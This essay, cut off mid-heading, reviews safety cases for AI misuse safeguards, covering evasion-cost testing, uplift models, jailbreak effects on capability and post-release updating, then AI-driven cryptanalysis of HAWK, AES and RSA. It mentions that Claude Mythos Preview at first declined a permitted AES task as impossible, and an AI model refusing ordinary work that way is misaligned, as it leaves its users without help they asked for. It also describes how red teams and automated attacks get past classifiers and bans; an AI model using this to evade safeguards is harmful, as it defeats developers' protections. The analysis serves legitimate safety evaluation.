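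Layered safeguards are harder still to fit into the formula. The study compared an attacker with a single target model, but a system with separate classifiers contains several models, and it isn't obvious which model's score should count. A classifier might be much less capable than the model it protects and still be good at its narrow task. Account bans also matter, because making 25 attempts at each of 50 requests means sending 1,250 suspicious queries, and a developer that watches for them might ban the attacker long before the last one.

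*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) supports the pattern only in part. Weak attackers got almost nothing from their targets, as expected from the capability gap, but larger models from the same family were not reliably better attackers. On two topics, Holocaust denial and claims about race and IQ, even Claude Opus 4.7 could not get past the targets' refusals in a five-turn conversation. A more capable attacker may therefore gain nothing on some requests, at least in a short exchange. The experiment doesn't establish whether models can refuse as firmly when a request concerns biology or software security, where legitimate users often need similar help.

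## How can a safety case cover attackers who appear after release?

Forecasts of attackers' strength are too rough for a developer to know at launch who will be attacking its model a year later and with what tools. The developer may not need to know this if it keeps testing its safeguards after release and can quickly repair them or restrict the model. It then only has to show that the risk will stay acceptable until it can react. Clymer and colleagues built their May 2025 example safety case on this idea, with a forecast that covers only the next month.

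The top claim is that, with safeguards in place, the AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from some class of risks above a threshold *T*, which could be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. To support this claim, the developer has to show that the assistant adds to the danger only by helping novices along one known route to harm, that the risk from this help stays below *T* as long as the developer follows certain procedures, and that the safeguards will stay in place throughout. The argument works only for models that run on the developer's own computers, because nobody can recall an open-weight model when a stronger attacker appears.

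### Measuring evasion cost

The developer first has experts choose harmful requests that represent what a real attacker would need to ask. Each member of the red team tries to get answers to these requests, in any order, and a grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Plotting the number of requests answered against the time spent gives an evasion-cost curve for each tester. This curve is more informative than the time to the first jailbreak because it shows whether a tester who has found one jailbreak can get later answers with almost no further work.

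Account bans would distort this test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. So the developer lets them continue, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. It estimates that time from a separate team's attempts to evade the identity checks and from expert judgement about illegal methods the team can't try.

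The test also has to change when safeguards are updated, because a tester with a universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered before the developer's next daily update. A real novice has other work to do between questions, and in the example experts judge that more than three answers a day would bring no extra benefit. The test therefore triggers an update after every three answered requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. Finally, the developer combines the testers' curves and extrapolates them to estimate how long an attacker would need for any number of requests.

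To keep up with attackers who appear later, the testers continue searching for months after the release. They may use anything a novice could get, including other AI models, jailbreaks posted online and a budget for black markets. The developer pays its contractors a bonus for success and makes sure they hold no shares in the company. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay. If someone starts selling a better attack tool, the testers can get it as soon as attackers can, and the measured evasion cost falls even if the developer didn't predict the tool.

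### From evasion cost to expected harm

An evasion cost of 60 days may be plenty or far too little, depending on how many people would keep trying for that long. Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model to work this out. It starts from a formula for the expected harm per year:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

- *R* is the risk, meaning the expected harm per year.
- *a* is the expected number of attempts per year. An attempt is a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.
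- *D* is the expected damage from each successful attempt.
- *t* is the time an attacker puts into an attempt, and *f*(*t*) is the probability density of that time across attackers.
- *p*(*t*) is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker puts in time *t*.

The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers, from those who give up after a couple of weeks to those who carry on for a year. The developer calculates *R* once for a world with the safeguarded model and once for a world without the model. The uplift, *U*, is the difference:

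*U* = *R*(safeguarded model) − *R*(no model)

Only *p*(*t*) changes between the two risk calculations. Experts estimate p_none(*t*), the probability of success without the model, and p_pre(*t*), the probability with an unprotected version of it. The risk without the model has to use p_none. At least one version of the paper prints p_pre there, which must be a mistake. With p_pre, the formula would compare the safeguarded model with the unprotected one, and since safeguards only slow attackers down, the uplift could never be above zero, however dangerous the model was.

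The developer still needs p_post(*t*), the probability of success with the safeguarded model, and this is where the red team's results come in. Suppose an attacker with the unprotected model makes *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Let *E*(*r*) be the total time the attacker needs to evade the safeguards for those *r* requests. It is a random variable, because some attackers will be quicker than others. Then:

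p_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = p_pre(*r*/*Q*)

In this mathematical model, the attacker gets the same answers and has the same chance of success as with an unprotected AI model, but *E*(*r*) days later. Under these assumptions, safeguards prevent harm only because some attackers give up during the delay.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Novices make 20 attempts a year. An attacker makes 10 requests a day and needs answers to 200. An attacker who gets them all has a 5% chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier fails. The integral then reduces to the share of attackers who persist long enough, multiplied by 5%.

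Without safeguards, the attempt takes 20 days. At launch, the red team's results imply that evasion adds 60 days, for a total of 80, and 5% of attackers would persist that long. The expected number of successes is 20 × 5% × 5%, or 0.05 a year. Then AI tools cut the evasion time to 6 days. The attempt now takes 26 days, 40% of attackers persist, and the expected number of successes rises to 20 × 40% × 5%, or 0.4 a year.

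| Situation | Days of evasion | Total days | Attackers who persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 60 | 80 | 5% | 0.05 |
| With better AI tools | 6 | 26 | 40% | 0.4 |
| Safeguards useless | 0 | 20 | 50% | 0.5 |

The developer has changed nothing, yet the risk has risen from one success every 20 years to two every five years. If each success did $100 million of damage, the expected harm would rise from $5 million to $40 million a year. The remaining six days of evasion make the risk only a fifth lower than it would be with no safeguards.

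How much the new tools raise the risk depends heavily on the share of attackers who persist. If 10% of them would carry on for 26 days, the tools would only double the risk. The red team can't measure that share, because paid testers reveal little about how long someone who wants to cause a disaster would keep trying. Clymer and colleagues take it from surveys of experts.

Subtracting the risk without the model also means that the uplift can be low when the overall danger is high. Suppose that attackers without the model would succeed 0.02 times a year, so that the better tools raise the uplift from 0.03 to 0.38. If open-weight models later improved so much that attackers could succeed 0.3 times a year without this developer's model, its uplift would fall to 0.1, but the public would still face 0.4 successes a year. The developer can fairly say that it isn't responsible for harm that would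 happen anyway, but that harm is still part of the danger to the public.

### The one-month grace period

The developer in the example follows three policies. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below *T*. It keeps testing for as long as the model is on sale. If the tests predict that the risk will exceed *T*, it reduces the risk within a one-month grace period by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month length arbitrary; it stands in for however long a developer cautiously expects to need.

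The grace period depends on a subclaim that the tests give a cautious upper limit on the risk one month ahead. If the highest risk that could arise in the coming month is below *T*, and the developer can always correct the problem within a month, the risk should never reach *T*.

The paper gives two different starting points for the developer's month. In the summary, the month starts when the developer notices that risk is rising towards the threshold. In the full version of the safety case, it starts when the developer identifies risk above the threshold, which would allow up to a month of excessive risk. Only the summary's wording is consistent with the promise to stay below *T*.

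Extrapolating the evasion-cost curves can warn of safeguards that weaken gradually, but a universal jailbreak could suddenly make them useless. Clymer and colleagues simulate this worst case. In each run, novices begin their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a jailbreak makes the safeguards completely ineffective. Attackers partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed the unprotected model allows. Averaged over many runs, the annual risk climbs after the jailbreak and levels off at a higher value.

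With the paper's example settings, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. A developer that needs one month to respond therefore has about two months to notice the problem. The delay exists because even attackers with a perfect jailbreak take a long time to finish an attempt in the simulation.

Other settings could easily give a different answer. In the invented example above, an attacker who faces no safeguards needs 20 days, so the risk would rise to 0.5 successes per year within a one-month grace period. A month at that rate would add about 0.04 expected successes, nearly as many as the intact safeguards allowed in a year. The three-month figure shouldn't reassure a developer that hasn't run the simulation with its own estimates.

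The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when. This seems optimistic if the jailbreak becomes public, because people who had never considered an attempt might then make one. In the formula, tripling the number of attempts triples the risk. Repairing the safeguards also wouldn't take back the answers that attackers had already received.

### What would break the argument

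Some harms happen too fast for this approach. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and that the case is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause harm. They leave these threats as an open problem. Many cyberattacks might be among them, and there are also so many ways to do damage with software that no set of test requests could represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing with malware tasks that are unusually easy to get help with or close to harmless work. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get it with the rest.

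Automation could let attackers carry out slow harms quickly. The uplift model assumes that an attacker makes a fixed number of requests a day and gains nothing from making more. This is reasonable for a novice working alone by hand, but less so for someone whose AI agents do the work between requests. If the attacker in the invented example could use 100 answers a day, the 200 requests would take two days, and the whole attempt, including six days of evasion, would take eight. The model wouldn't count this as an attempt, because it assumes that nobody can succeed in under two weeks.

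A red team that falls behind the attackers is even more dangerous, because it also leaves the developer without a warning that its safeguards are failing. Testers can keep up with public tools by buying them, but they can't do this with private ones. The automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers was private until AISI announced it. If a criminal group had built it first, the evasion-cost curves would have stayed high, the forecast for the next month would have looked fine, and the grace period would never have begun.

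The example is also weak on the developer's own conduct, because the only evidence that the developer will correct problems within a month is its written policies. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release. The results of such drills would be better evidence than written policies, especially if the drills included restricting access to a profitable product.

Finally, they describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They say some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. But caution at every step could produce a risk estimate so high that the developer stops taking it seriously. They still think an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right for comparing situations, such as evasion times of 60 days and 6 days, because many of the errors cancel out. The argument is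 much less convincing when a developer has to decide whether the risk is just below or just above *T*.

### Is a jailbroken model a weaker one?

The uplift model assumes that answers obtained through a jailbreak are as good as the unprotected model's. *The Jailbreak Tax* reported that jailbreaks cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%. If that held for today's models, an attacker who got past the safeguards would often get bad advice, and a developer might be able to relax the assumption.

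Strong models mostly keep their capabilities when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five Claude models. They tested the models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

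The average also hides the most important cases, since an attacker can choose the jailbreak that does the least damage to the model's answers. AISI's automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers, the attack got 92–100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers. Versions of the attack that evaded the classifiers better did no more damage to the model's answers, so a developer can't expect stronger classifiers to force attackers to accept worse answers.

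Suppose that an attacker's chance of success falls by roughly the same proportion as the model's accuracy. The invented example's 0.4 successes a year would become about 0.27 with Haiku 4.5's average loss of accuracy, but 0.37 with Opus 4.6's. A developer that counted on a one-third reduction for the older model would lose most of that reduction with the newer one. These figures support Zhu and colleagues' recommendation that safety cases for frontier models should not rely on a meaningful loss of ability.

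Long tasks may be an exception. Jailbroken models lost more on questions that required reasoning than on those that mainly required recall, and in a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Long tasks are also closer than exam questions to what a serious attacker would want. But one early experiment is weak support for a safety case, and the trend across models suggests that the loss will shrink.

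### Updating the case from live evidence

If a safety case depends on continuous testing, developers have to update it when the test results change, but their published commitments to do so can be vague. Under its framework, Google DeepMind may update its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends this process but recommends more detail on what would make an update necessary.

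Outside reviewers found a similar gap in a Google DeepMind safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, but the problem is the same for misuse. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) recommend that reviewers ask how long a case stays valid and why, and that the case itself explain which observations would invalidate it. Their review took six people about one day a week for three months. That is too long for a one-month grace period, so outsiders would have to approve the rules for updating a case beforehand and check later that the developer had followed them.

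*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for such rules. After each update to a system, the developer shows that it followed a set procedure for changes, that the new version is no less safe than the old one, and that certain safety indicators remain within limits declared in advance. Every piece of evidence carries a date and a link to the version it came from.

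This works well for changes to the system. But new attackers can make an unchanged system unsafe, and comparing versions may not reveal this, because a new tool could weaken the old and new safeguards equally. A developer using the template would need to add triggers for events outside the company, such as the release of a much stronger open-weight model.

Other researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence a claim deserves as evidence arrives. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide confidence into three parts that add up to 1. After *r* good observations and *s* bad ones, the parts are:

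belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

Ten good observations and no bad ones give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. After a bad observation, Herd and colleagues add a penalty that moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, so confidence drops at once and recovers slowly. Ordinary statistics would make only a small correction for one bad observation after a long good run. Herd and colleagues tested the penalty method on a simulated driving system that must detect traffic cones at roadworks, and counted an observation as bad when the system missed at least half of the nearby cones.

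The lopsided rule would suit safeguards, because one universal jailbreak should outweigh many weeks without one. The formula for belief is harder to apply to them. After 1,000 red-team hours without a successful attack, it gives a belief of 0.998, however skilled the testers were. Herd and colleagues add uncertainty when they don't know how good the data are, but someone still has to decide how much to add.

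Unlike traffic cones, attackers can also choose when to cause trouble. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that they may save their best jailbreaks for more capable models, so a month without incidents is weaker evidence for safeguards than for cone detectors. Herd and colleagues suggest an idea for future work that may be more useful here, which is to let uncertainty grow with time whenever no new evidence comes in. A developer that did this would have to keep testing to maintain its confidence, which seems right when attackers' tools improve every few months.

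### The objection from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue more broadly that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the practice, which the British nuclear industry introduced in 1965. In older industries, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the operator retires the system. AI researchers tend to write one for a finished model and argue that the model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by comparison, are safe because engineers reduced the chance of harm throughout development, and successful test flights are only part of the evidence.

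Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving what the developer already wanted to do. They propose that developers first list the hazards and try to eliminate each one. Where that is impossible, the developer reduces the risk, records what remains, and names someone responsible for accepting it. The developer tracks all this in a hazard log from development to retirement.

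The criticism only partly fits the 2025 example. Clymer and colleagues plan for testing and repair for as long as the model is on sale, so their case extends well beyond launch day. But they start with a model that is already dangerous, and they discuss only in an appendix how to make the model itself less dangerous, such as by removing harmful material from its training data.

This omission matters a great deal when planning for future attackers. Safeguards increase *E*(*r*), the time needed for evasion, but better attack tools can shrink that time to almost nothing. Removing dangerous knowledge lowers p_pre, the chance of success with the unprotected model, and a better jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. In the invented example, halving the 5% chance of success would halve the risk in every row of the table, including the row where the safeguards fail completely.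 Measures outside the model, such as fixing vulnerable infrastructure, can also limit the damage when safeguards fail.

Developers have good reason not to rely on these methods alone, because they are unproven. Clymer and colleagues note that filtering the training data may not work, since dangerous knowledge often has legitimate uses too, and that researchers have managed to undo current methods for erasing knowledge after training. These weaknesses don't justify leaving the methods out of the safety case, where the developer could record what it tried and how much the worst case improved.

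Another possible reply is that AI is too different from nuclear plants and aircraft. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's abilities after training it, so they can't list every hazard in advance as a traditional safety case would require. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, and expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI. They also recognise that developers' published evaluations and safety reports already resemble parts of a hazard log. But if new hazards keep appearing, developers have even more reason to log them.

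Developers could also defend safety cases as tools for their own decisions, a use the UK AI Security Institute describes. A company may well make better decisions when it has to write down its reasoning, even if the document would not satisfy a nuclear regulator. But paper safety would be hardest to detect in an internal document, because the people who check the argument may work for the company that wants to release the model.

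The two approaches differ most over when a developer may stop reducing risk. In the 2025 example, a developer has met its obligation once the estimated risk is below *T*, although Clymer and colleagues expect that developers would try to reduce it further. British safety law generally requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under that rule, a developer whose estimate was well below *T* would still have to adopt an improvement to its safeguards that took little effort. The improvement would give some protection against attackers the developer had failed to foresee and against errors in the estimate.

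## How do cryptographers choose a security margin, and has AI eroded it?

Cryptographers estimate how much work the best known attack on an encryption method would take, then make the method strong enough to allow for decades of faster computers and better mathematics. AI models tested these margins unusually hard in 2026. They found an attack that ended a promising new signature scheme's candidacy, but they did not weaken the most closely studied cipher in any way that matters in practice.

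### Security levels

The simplest way to break a cipher is to try every key. A key of *n* bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. On the same scale, a cryptographic method has a security level of *n* bits if the best known attack on it takes about 2^n steps.

The security level can be far below the key's length. RSA, a widely used public-key method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors, but there are much faster ways to do this than trying every possibility. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) compares official minimums. NIST, the US standards agency, pairs a 112-bit level with 2,048-bit RSA keys, while Germany's information security agency pairs 128 bits with 3,000-bit keys.

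A security level can also fall suddenly, because it depends on which attacks people know about. In 2023 a research institute in the United Arab Emirates set a series of puzzles based on McEliece, another public-key method, and labelled each with the work that a crude search would need. By the deadline in May 2024, the hardest puzzle anyone had solved was labelled 83 bits. Saarinen (2026) reports in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that he solved one labelled 252 bits in just over six minutes on a laptop, using an attack that came out of his experiments with AI. The attack works only on particular settings, and he doesn't claim to have broken Classic McEliece, the standardised version.

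Cipher designers leave a second kind of margin. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is the most widely used symmetric cipher, meaning that sender and receiver share the same key. It scrambles a message by repeating an operation called a round. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has 10 rounds. Researchers have long had attacks on versions shortened to 7 rounds that work in theory but are far from practical. The other three rounds are a margin against better attacks.

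### Projecting attackers to a target year

Key-size recommendations often came without reasons until Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), set out a method that anyone could check and adjust. They based key sizes on how long the information must stay protected, how difficult an attack must be, how attackers' computing resources will grow, and how much mathematical methods of attack will improve.

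Lenstra and Verheul define "out of reach" by comparison with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 1977 cipher with a 56-bit key that most of their readers knew. By default, they assume that DES was good enough for commercial use until 1982. They then calculate how long a key must be for an attack in the target year to be as infeasible as an attack on DES was in 1982. Users who trusted DES for longer, or never trusted it, can change the date.

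They considered the simpler rule of making each key a million times harder to break than the largest key anyone has broken. They rejected it partly because the factor is arbitrary, and partly because they thought it naive to assume that published attacks are the best in existence. They tell a story about Michael Wiener, who in 1993 presented a design for a $1 million machine that could find a DES key in 3.5 hours. Someone offered him a similar machine, already five years old, at 85% of the cost.

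For the growth in resources, Lenstra and Verheul assume that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. For a symmetric cipher about as fast as DES, this gives:

key length for year *y* = 56 + (*y* − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10)

The two fractions are the number of times computing power per dollar and budgets double each year. For 2026 the result is 56 + 44 × 0.767, or 90 bits after rounding. The formula does not account for better mathematics, because Lenstra and Verheul assume that users will replace any symmetric cipher for which someone finds a shortcut.

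They couldn't assume this for RSA, because better factoring methods had helped attackers about as much as faster hardware had since the 1970s. So they assumed that mathematical progress halves the work of breaking a given RSA key every 18 months, and arrived at a key length of 2,236 bits for 2026.

The same assumptions show how much security a system loses over 15 years:

| What improves | Doubling time | Bits lost in 15 years |
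|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 18 months | 10 |
| Attackers' budgets | 10 years | 1.5 |
| Mathematics of factoring (RSA only) | 18 months | 10 |

Ten doublings make attackers 1,024 times stronger, which reduces security by 10 bits. In total, a symmetric cipher loses 11.5 bits and RSA loses 21.5. RSA's loss is equivalent to facing an attacker about three million times stronger, but a designer who expects it can add 22 bits of security at the start.

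By this reckoning, a 128-bit symmetric key is 38 bits longer than necessary in 2026. If the required length grows by 0.767 bits a year, that surplus would last about 50 years. If attackers' computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI computing did in the year to mid-2026, it would last about 28 years. So even a large error in the forecast would leave plenty of time to react.

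Margins of this size slow symmetric ciphers only slightly, because they require just a few more bits or rounds. They slow RSA more. Lenstra and Verheul calculated that RSA keys meant to be safe until 2040 would be about three times as long as the 1,024-bit keys then in common use, and 9 to 27 times slower to use. Designers compete on speed and size, so a scheme with a generous margin may lose to one with a smaller margin.

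### Erosion and collapse

Lenstra and Verheul's projection covers attackers who improve steadily, but they warned that "a single bright idea" could make any popular method much weaker than expected, or worthless. This had already happened in the 1980s, when a new kind of attack suddenly broke a family of public-key methods based on the knapsack problem.

They had particular trouble with elliptic-curve encryption, a public-key method for which nobody had found a general shortcut attack. They suggested 170-bit keys for 2026 if the mathematics of attacking it did not improve, and 205-bit keys if it improved as quickly as it had against RSA. But they also feared that any real advance would break the method so badly that the extra 35 bits would not help.

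SIKE, a candidate for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, had survived years of public review in NIST's competition when researchers broke it completely, in about an hour on a laptop. Longer keys couldn't have saved it, because the computation needed for the attack grew too slowly with key length. Even a careful 15-year projection of SIKE's security level would have been useless.

A security margin protects users if a discovery reduces the work needed for an attack by a limited factor, but not if it removes most of the difficulty the method depends on. The two cases can look the same before the discovery, so cryptographers rely mainly on a method's history and prefer methods that many people have tried to break for a long time.

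### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers published it in 2022 and intended it to be fast, compact and resistant to quantum computers. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* announced in May 2026 that HAWK had got through another 18 months of evaluation.

NIST had warned that a primary challenge for HAWK would be gaining a better understanding of its "relatively novel security assumptions", according to a participant in the mailing-list discussion *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had also shown that a particular kind of mathematical discovery would halve the scheme's bits of security, though nobody had yet made one that applied to HAWK.

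Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found an attack on HAWK that expert reviewers had missed in two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

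Anthropic demonstrated the attack on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a target. The expected work fell by a factor of 67 million, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program needs about three hours and 42 minutes on a large server. The estimates for the two versions intended for real use also fell:

| Version | Work before | Work after | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
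| HAWK-256 (test target) | 2^64 | 2^38 | 26 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 42 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 106 |

Anthropic measured the work needed to attack the test version differently from the other two, so the losses aren't strictly comparable. Both larger versions remain impractical to attack. But HAWK-512 was meant to provide 128 bits of security, and the cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, estimates that the attack leaves it with at most 108, and speculatively as few as 81.

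Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions for RSA, which include steady mathematical progress, imply that it loses 1.43 bits of security a year. At that rate, losing 42 bits would take 29 years. HAWK-512 lost 42 bits in less than three days of machine work. Larger versions of HAWK are still much harder to break than smaller ones, and doubling the key size would restore the original level of security, so HAWK did not collapse as SIKE did.

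The designers decided that HAWK wasn't worth repairing and withdrew it on 29 July, about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026). They had known about the attack since June, when Anthropic showed it to them. They explained that the straightforward repairs, including doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive. HAWK's appeal was that it was small and fast, and a security margin large enough to withstand the attack would have removed that advantage.

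AI also helped show that another proposed attack on the same scheme was invalid. In June a group that included the cryptographer Cong Ling had proposed a much more powerful attack, which depended on several unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent 48 hours and perhaps a few hundred prompts trying to implement it with AI models, and found that one of the assumptions didn't hold. Ling accepted that AI had been faster than his group both at finding a valid attack and at checking an invalid one. He told colleagues that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis" and said that in the worst case AI might break every system people have designed.

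### AES and other ciphers

The result on AES was much less dramatic. Mythos Preview made the best attack of its type on the 7-round version 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of about 8 to 10 bits. The attacker still needs about 2^105 messages of their choice encrypted under the same secret key, which would take more than a quadrillion years to obtain at a billion a second. The attack doesn't reach an eighth round, so all three spare rounds remain.

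Anthropic reported early results on two other ciphers:

| Cipher | Full rounds | Rounds attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | 200–800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA | 24 | 13 | From 2^86 steps to under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 32 | 6 | A practical attack, where the published work needed over 2^90 decryptions |

LEA, a cipher for small devices, is the clearest example of why ciphers have spare rounds. The best known attack on a 13-round version used to take 2^86 steps, which was far out of reach, but an ordinary computer can now break that version. This is a much larger change than the one for AES. LEA's users are not in danger, because the full cipher has 11 more rounds, but a design that used only 13 rounds to save computation would have looked safe the year before.

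Aumasson thinks the most significant result may be that Mythos Preview found no stronger attack on AES. How reassuring this is depends on how hard the model tried. At first it wouldn't work on the problem because it judged that improving on the known attacks was impossible, and it made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for original ideas. Its failure to break full AES is good evidence of security mainly because it adds to 25 years of failures by people who had every reason to try. The same failure would be much weaker evidence for a cipher without that history.

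Attacks that need too much computation to run are hard to check. A researcher can confirm the HAWK-256 attack by using it to forge a signature. The model took about a week to find the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If AI models start to produce many such results, cryptographers may be unsure for months which security levels have really fallen.

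### Broader tests

HAWK and AES are only two targets, and Anthropic publicised them because the results were good. CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks drawn mainly from four NIST competitions, gives a more systematic picture. Researchers from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and several other universities tested five models on it, including one open-weight model. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces their summary. The models broke 65–86% of the schemes with already known practical attacks. Among schemes with no known practical attack, they broke 6 to 12 at full strength and 24 to 61 scaled-down variants.

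The first figure is the least informative, because the known attacks may have been in the models' training data. The full-strength breaks are more worrying. The models also found a previously unknown flaw in one scheme's design and an error in another's security proof. But many old competition entries are designs that few people studied closely and nobody uses. Schneier, a veteran cryptographer, called the results early but worth watching.

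Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to attack more recent proposals. Eight published constructions fell short of their stated settings or claims, while the agents found no attack on three other targets. Naskrecki places the failures one level above the schemes' mathematical assumptions, which means a scheme could be broken even if the underlying problem was as hard as its designers believed. Longer keys do not fix a design error. Lenstra and Verheul made a similar point 25 years earlier, observing that nearly all the failures they had seen came from badly designed protocols or weak passwords, not short keys.

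Factoring is the best check on their projection because public records go back decades. The record for an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's Devin coding agent. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. In both cases, AI agents adapted existing software.

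The two records set in 16 days were a small advance when measured in bits of security. By the rule that Lenstra and Verheul used to extrapolate factoring times, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one, a difference of less than 3 bits. Under their projection, attackers would have gained more than 9 bits between the 2020 record and September 2026. The projection has also been too pessimistic over the long run. On their assumptions, an effort comparable to the one that broke a 512-bit key in 1999 would now break a key of about 1,500 bits.

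The records suggest that short keys are no longer safe. Breaking a 1,024-bit key takes only about 30 times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number, and Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now do it. Breaking a 2,048-bit key takes up to 35 billion times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number. That is a margin of about 35 bits, enough for 24 years at Lenstra and Verheul's rate, provided that nobody finds a fundamentally better way to factor.

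### What survived, and what outsiders can't see

The margins that held best belong to widely studied symmetric ciphers, partly because their designers can mix data in a deliberately untidy way and repeat the process until no useful pattern remains. A public-key method needs a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction but hard to reverse without the secret key. Few known problems have this structure, and the structure itself may give an attacker something to exploit. Long study can uncover the worst weaknesses before people depend on a method, but HAWK's mathematics was too new to have been studied much.

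The main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, have also survived so far. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results from an internal research version of Claude. One describes a better way for a quantum computer to attack the two standards, but Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take far more steps than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of the family of methods to which the standards belong. Saarinen expects AI to improve security overall, because "AI can't find bugs that aren't there" and designers can use the same models to repair a scheme before anyone adopts it.

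That argument is less comforting for methods already in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected methods, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish how they found the flaws.

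US agencies had already given mixed signals about how serious the discoveries were. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) quotes a notice from the National Security Agency that called them "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement the same day, three agencies, including the NSA, reported no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the attacks still require a lot of resources, but far fewer than anyone had thought. The margin would then have worked as intended, giving users time to move to other methods.

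Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether the flaws reduce the security of the affected methods by 10 bits or 60. They can still calculate margins from the best published attacks, such as the 35 bits for 2,048-bit RSA, but two companies and some government officials now know of better attacks on some methods in use. Lenstra and Verheul thought it safe to assume that unpublished work was many years ahead of published work. They therefore never treated the lack of a published break as proof that a key was safe, and used published attacks only to estimate how much work an attack would take.

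## How could a margin be measured for an AI safeguard?

A safeguard's security margin would be the gap between the effort needed for the easiest known attack and the level of effort that too many real attackers could manage. Developers can estimate the effort an attack takes today, though the estimate depends on the unit they choose. They have no agreed figure for the level at which protection fails, so they mostly add a buffer to their tests and products without knowing how much protection it provides.

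### Four ways to count the cost

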